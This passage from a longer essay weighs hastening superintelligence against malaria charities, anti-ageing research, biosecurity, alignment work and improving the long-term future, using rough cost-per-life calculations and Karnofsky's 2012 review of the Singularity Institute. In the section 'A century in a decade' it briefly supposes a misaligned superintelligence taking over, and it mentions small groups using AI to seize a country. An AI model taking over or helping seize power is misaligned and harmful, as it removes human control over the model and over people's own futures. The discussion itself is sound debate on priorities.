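A donor who could bring the singularity forward by a day for less than about $600 million would therefore save more lives than these charities would with the same money. The limit might be somewhat higher, because the charities couldn't spend that much and still save lives at their present cost. GiveWell directed about $427 million in 2025, only about $124 million of it to its top charities, going by the figures in its *Metrics Report 2025*.

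A small increase in the risk of extinction can cancel the gain from hastening the singularity. Hurrying it by a day would save about 170,000 people, or 2 in 100,000 of the 8.3 billion now alive. If it also raises the chance of extinction by 2 in 100,000, it kills as many living people on average as it saves. For a total utilitarian who expects a billion-year future, the limit on added risk is 1 in 365 billion, more than seven million times as strict.

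The example also overstates the gain. Even in Bostrom's models, 0.07% of people still die each year after a successful launch, or about 16,000 a day. And if the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, an earlier date helps only in the other 80% of cases, so the limit on added risk falls to 1.6 in 100,000. On the other hand, the example counts only longer life and leaves out the other benefits of superintelligence, such as an end to poverty and pain.

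A three-year-old who survives malaria this year will probably still be alive in 2070. If superintelligence arrives before then and goes well, it would extend that child's life by centuries too. This is one reason to count a life saved from malaria the same as a life that superintelligence would extend.

The largest omission is what a day costs. Here is a guess that favours speed. Suppose that companies must spend some fixed total before they reach superintelligence, and that every dollar counts equally. A donation then brings the date forward by the time the industry would need to spend the same amount just before the finish. To match the malaria medicine, a gift of $4,000 has to gain half a second:

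| Industry's yearly spending at the finish | Time gained by $4,000 | Lives saved, at most |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1.3 seconds | 2.5 |
| $250 billion | 0.5 seconds | 1 |
| $500 billion | 0.25 seconds | 0.5 |
| $1 trillion | 0.13 seconds | 0.25 |

Donations to faster AI and to malaria medicine do about equal good when the AI industry spends about $250 billion a year. The industry has probably passed that already, although much of its spending goes to running existing models rather than developing new ones. If nine-tenths of a gift to AI only replaces what investors would have paid, the figures in the last column fall by a factor of ten. So even if speeding up AI adds no danger, a donor today has little reason to prefer it to malaria medicine.

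### Karnofsky's review

Even when a cause deserves money, a particular project may not. The best-known example is Holden Karnofsky's assessment of the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he accepted that AI brings enormous risks and benefits and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject, but he didn't think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit to learn more.

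Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave his full reasons in 2012. By then the Institute was working on safety, but most of his questions apply equally to a project for speed. He had three main objections to its plan:

- **A theory that nobody can test will probably fail.** Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had built a superintelligence with goals it believed to be safe, and that 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when people can't learn from trial and error.
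- **The Institute had ignored a safer design.** Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, and one that carries out its own best plan an agent. He thought an AGI could work as a tool, and could then help people design a safe agent.
- **The work would probably turn out to be irrelevant.** He gave a chance of over 90% that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant. Some of its work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before anyone had built a computer.

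Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the organisation. It had few endorsements from experts, it had passed up chances to test itself, and its staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and on teaching people to reason. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, over a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Thiel and Kurzweil supported it, but Karnofsky could not find a statement from either endorsing its specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general.

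Supporters often told him that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument and pointed out that the Institute's leaders did too. He also disagreed that people who care about a cause should fund an organisation because it is the only one working on that cause. They could instead put the money in a fund for reducing existential risk and wait for a better project.

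The Institute took the criticism well. Luke Muehlhauser, its new director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he phoned the Institute's advisers after his appointment, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that donations had kept it going until it found someone who could.

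Yudkowsky allowed that tools might be somewhat safer than agents, but thought the mathematics of a tool would be nearly as hard to get right. Another commenter worried that people might follow a plan too complicated for them to understand, and so do the harm themselves. A system administrator said that when a program answers a question reliably, he usually lets it act on the answer to save time. AI developers have since done much the same, and agents now do a large part of their programming.

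Karnofsky later changed his mind about the cause. He announced this in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* in September 2016 and explained it at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that experts ignored the Institute because they knew of strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked on AI, he got the impression that most of their colleagues were simply not interested. The warm reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* surprised him, and the success of reinforcement learning suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. In 2015 he worried that the same events had convinced everyone else, so that the cause was no longer neglected just as he saw its promise. After looking further, he decided that it was still an outstanding opportunity.

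He had been too pessimistic about the cause, but his doubts about the Institute's research look better founded, since MIRI's own leaders were later disappointed with the results. An advocate of speed likewise has to show that a particular laboratory or programme would bring the singularity forward, not just that an earlier one would be good.

### Malaria, ageing and pandemics

Supporters of global health have much better evidence. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in sub-Saharan Africa. GiveWell rates the evidence for the malaria medicine, the nets and the vaccination payments as exceptionally strong, because good studies have measured their effects and the charities monitor their work. A donor can be fairly confident that $4,000 will save about one life, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

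Aubrey de Grey, who worked as an AI engineer in the 1980s before he turned to biology, would put the effort into fighting ageing. He argues that ageing causes about two-thirds of all deaths and consists of seven kinds of damage to the body, such as mutations, waste that cells can't break down, and the loss of cells that the body doesn't replace. Doctors wouldn't have to prevent this damage if they could repair it every few decades. The first treatments wouldn't have to work perfectly either. If they gave a 60-year-old another 30 years, scientists would have those 30 years to develop better ones.

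If de Grey is right, bringing these treatments forward by a day would save about 113,000 lives. Saving that many people with malaria medicine would cost about $450 million. Unlike bringing AI forward by a day, it would add no obvious risk of extinction. But the plan is unproven. In 2005, 28 scientists who study ageing objected that none of his proposed treatments had been shown to lengthen the life of any organism. They were criticising his programme, not ageing research in general.

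People who expect powerful AI soon raise a different objection. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for drugs by hand now benefits patients mainly in the years before that happens. On that view, someone who wants to defeat ageing should do work that AI will still need, such as collecting good data.

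Advocates of biosecurity work rely on Ord's estimate of a one-in-30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century. If such a pandemic killed everyone, and the population stayed at its present size, cutting the risk by a tenth would save 28 million people on average, as many as hastening the singularity by 163 days. If the risk is 100 times smaller than Ord estimates, the equivalent is about a day and a half. Vaccines and disease monitoring also protect people from ordinary epidemics, though, so money spent on them isn't wasted if he is wrong.

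### An engineer's year

Skilled work may do more than money, because companies can raise another million dollars more easily than they can find another excellent researcher. Suppose that 10,000 people set the pace of AI and contribute equally. One more person's year of work would then bring superintelligence forward by a ten-thousandth of a year, or 53 minutes. About 6,200 people die in that time, roughly one every half-second. To save as many lives through malaria medicine, that person would have to donate $25 million.

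This is a much stronger case for speed than the donor's, and an exceptional engineer could save even more lives. But it assumes that nobody else would have done the work. If the company would otherwise have hired someone 95% as good, the engineer adds only the remaining 5%, or about 310 lives. The year's work also does more harm than good if it raises the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 1.3 million.

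The same engineer could work on alignment instead. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 83 million living people on average, the same number as hastening the singularity by 16 months at today's death toll. If 10,000 alignment researchers could achieve this in a year, each would save about 8,300 people. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to distinguish 8,300 from the 6,200 for hastening. On the total view, alignment is clearly better, because preventing extinction also saves all future generations, while hastening adds hardly anything for them.

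People who care only about those alive today have to consider who else would build AI models or make them safe. Safety work gets only a small share of the research computing power even at Anthropic, so it is probably still more neglected than building models. An engineer who is much better at building models than at making them safe might save more people by building them, but only if building models faster adds very little danger.

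### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that solving alignment would still leave too much undone. They expect a century of progress in about ten years across technology as a whole, as Amodei does for medicine. In March 2025 they estimated that, each year, the computing power available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

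To show why this worries them, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening at ten times the speed. The atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. But people wouldn't think any faster, so it would be as if the last century's technology had arrived at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

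A sceptic can reply that these problems will take care of themselves. If superintelligence is misaligned, it takes over and nothing else matters, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave some problems for later, including nanotechnology. But they give three reasons not to leave everything:

- **Some dangers come early.** A small group could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance if that group controlled it.
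- **Some bargains are possible only now.** While nobody knows who will win the race, the United States and China could each promise the other a share of the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them. After the race, the winner has no reason to agree.
- **Some work is slow.** Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians serve for years at a time, however clever their machines are.

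MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to spread data centres and chip production among several democracies, help civil servants use good AI, and begin writing laws for digital minds and for property in space. They also want developers to decide what an AI should do if a president orders it to break the constitution. Few people work on these questions, so an additional person could matter. But MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate what a dollar would achieve. People who prepare for an event that has never happened also get little feedback, which was one of Karnofsky's main complaints about the Singularity Institute.

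MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, makes a broader case for work of this kind. Let S be the chance that humanity survives this century, and F the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best possible. The expected value of the future is S × F. If S is 80% and F is 10%, then

making survival certain gains 20% × 10% = 2%

making the future as good as possible gains 80% × 90% = 72%

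The second gain is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. These numbers are close to MacAskill's own views, but the ratio depends heavily on them. If people who survive would build a future half as good as the best possible one, the ratio falls to 4.

The comparison also covers only scale. Nobody can solve either problem completely, and a dollar is still better spent on survival if it solves more than 36 times as large a share of that problem as it would of the other. MacAskill suspects that improving the future is less tractable than ensuring survival, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that the two deserve similar priority, and *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) makes the same claim. Hastening the Singularity raises neither S nor F unless it also makes humanity safer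 or wiser.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains one argument for haste. If researchers improved AI's algorithms now, fewer improvements would be left for AI to find once it took over the research, and a shortage of chips would limit its progress sooner. The intelligence explosion would begin earlier but last longer, and people would have more time to react when progress was fastest. Drexler made a similar point about nanotechnology in the 1990s.

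This is a reason to start sooner, not to finish sooner, but it may be hard to do one without the other. Better algorithms make AI more profitable, and the profits pay for more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse list three ways to slow the explosion: starting it early, having one group of countries build a comfortable lead, and having governments require safety tests before release. Of the three, only an early start loses its value as AI takes over the research, which it has begun to do.
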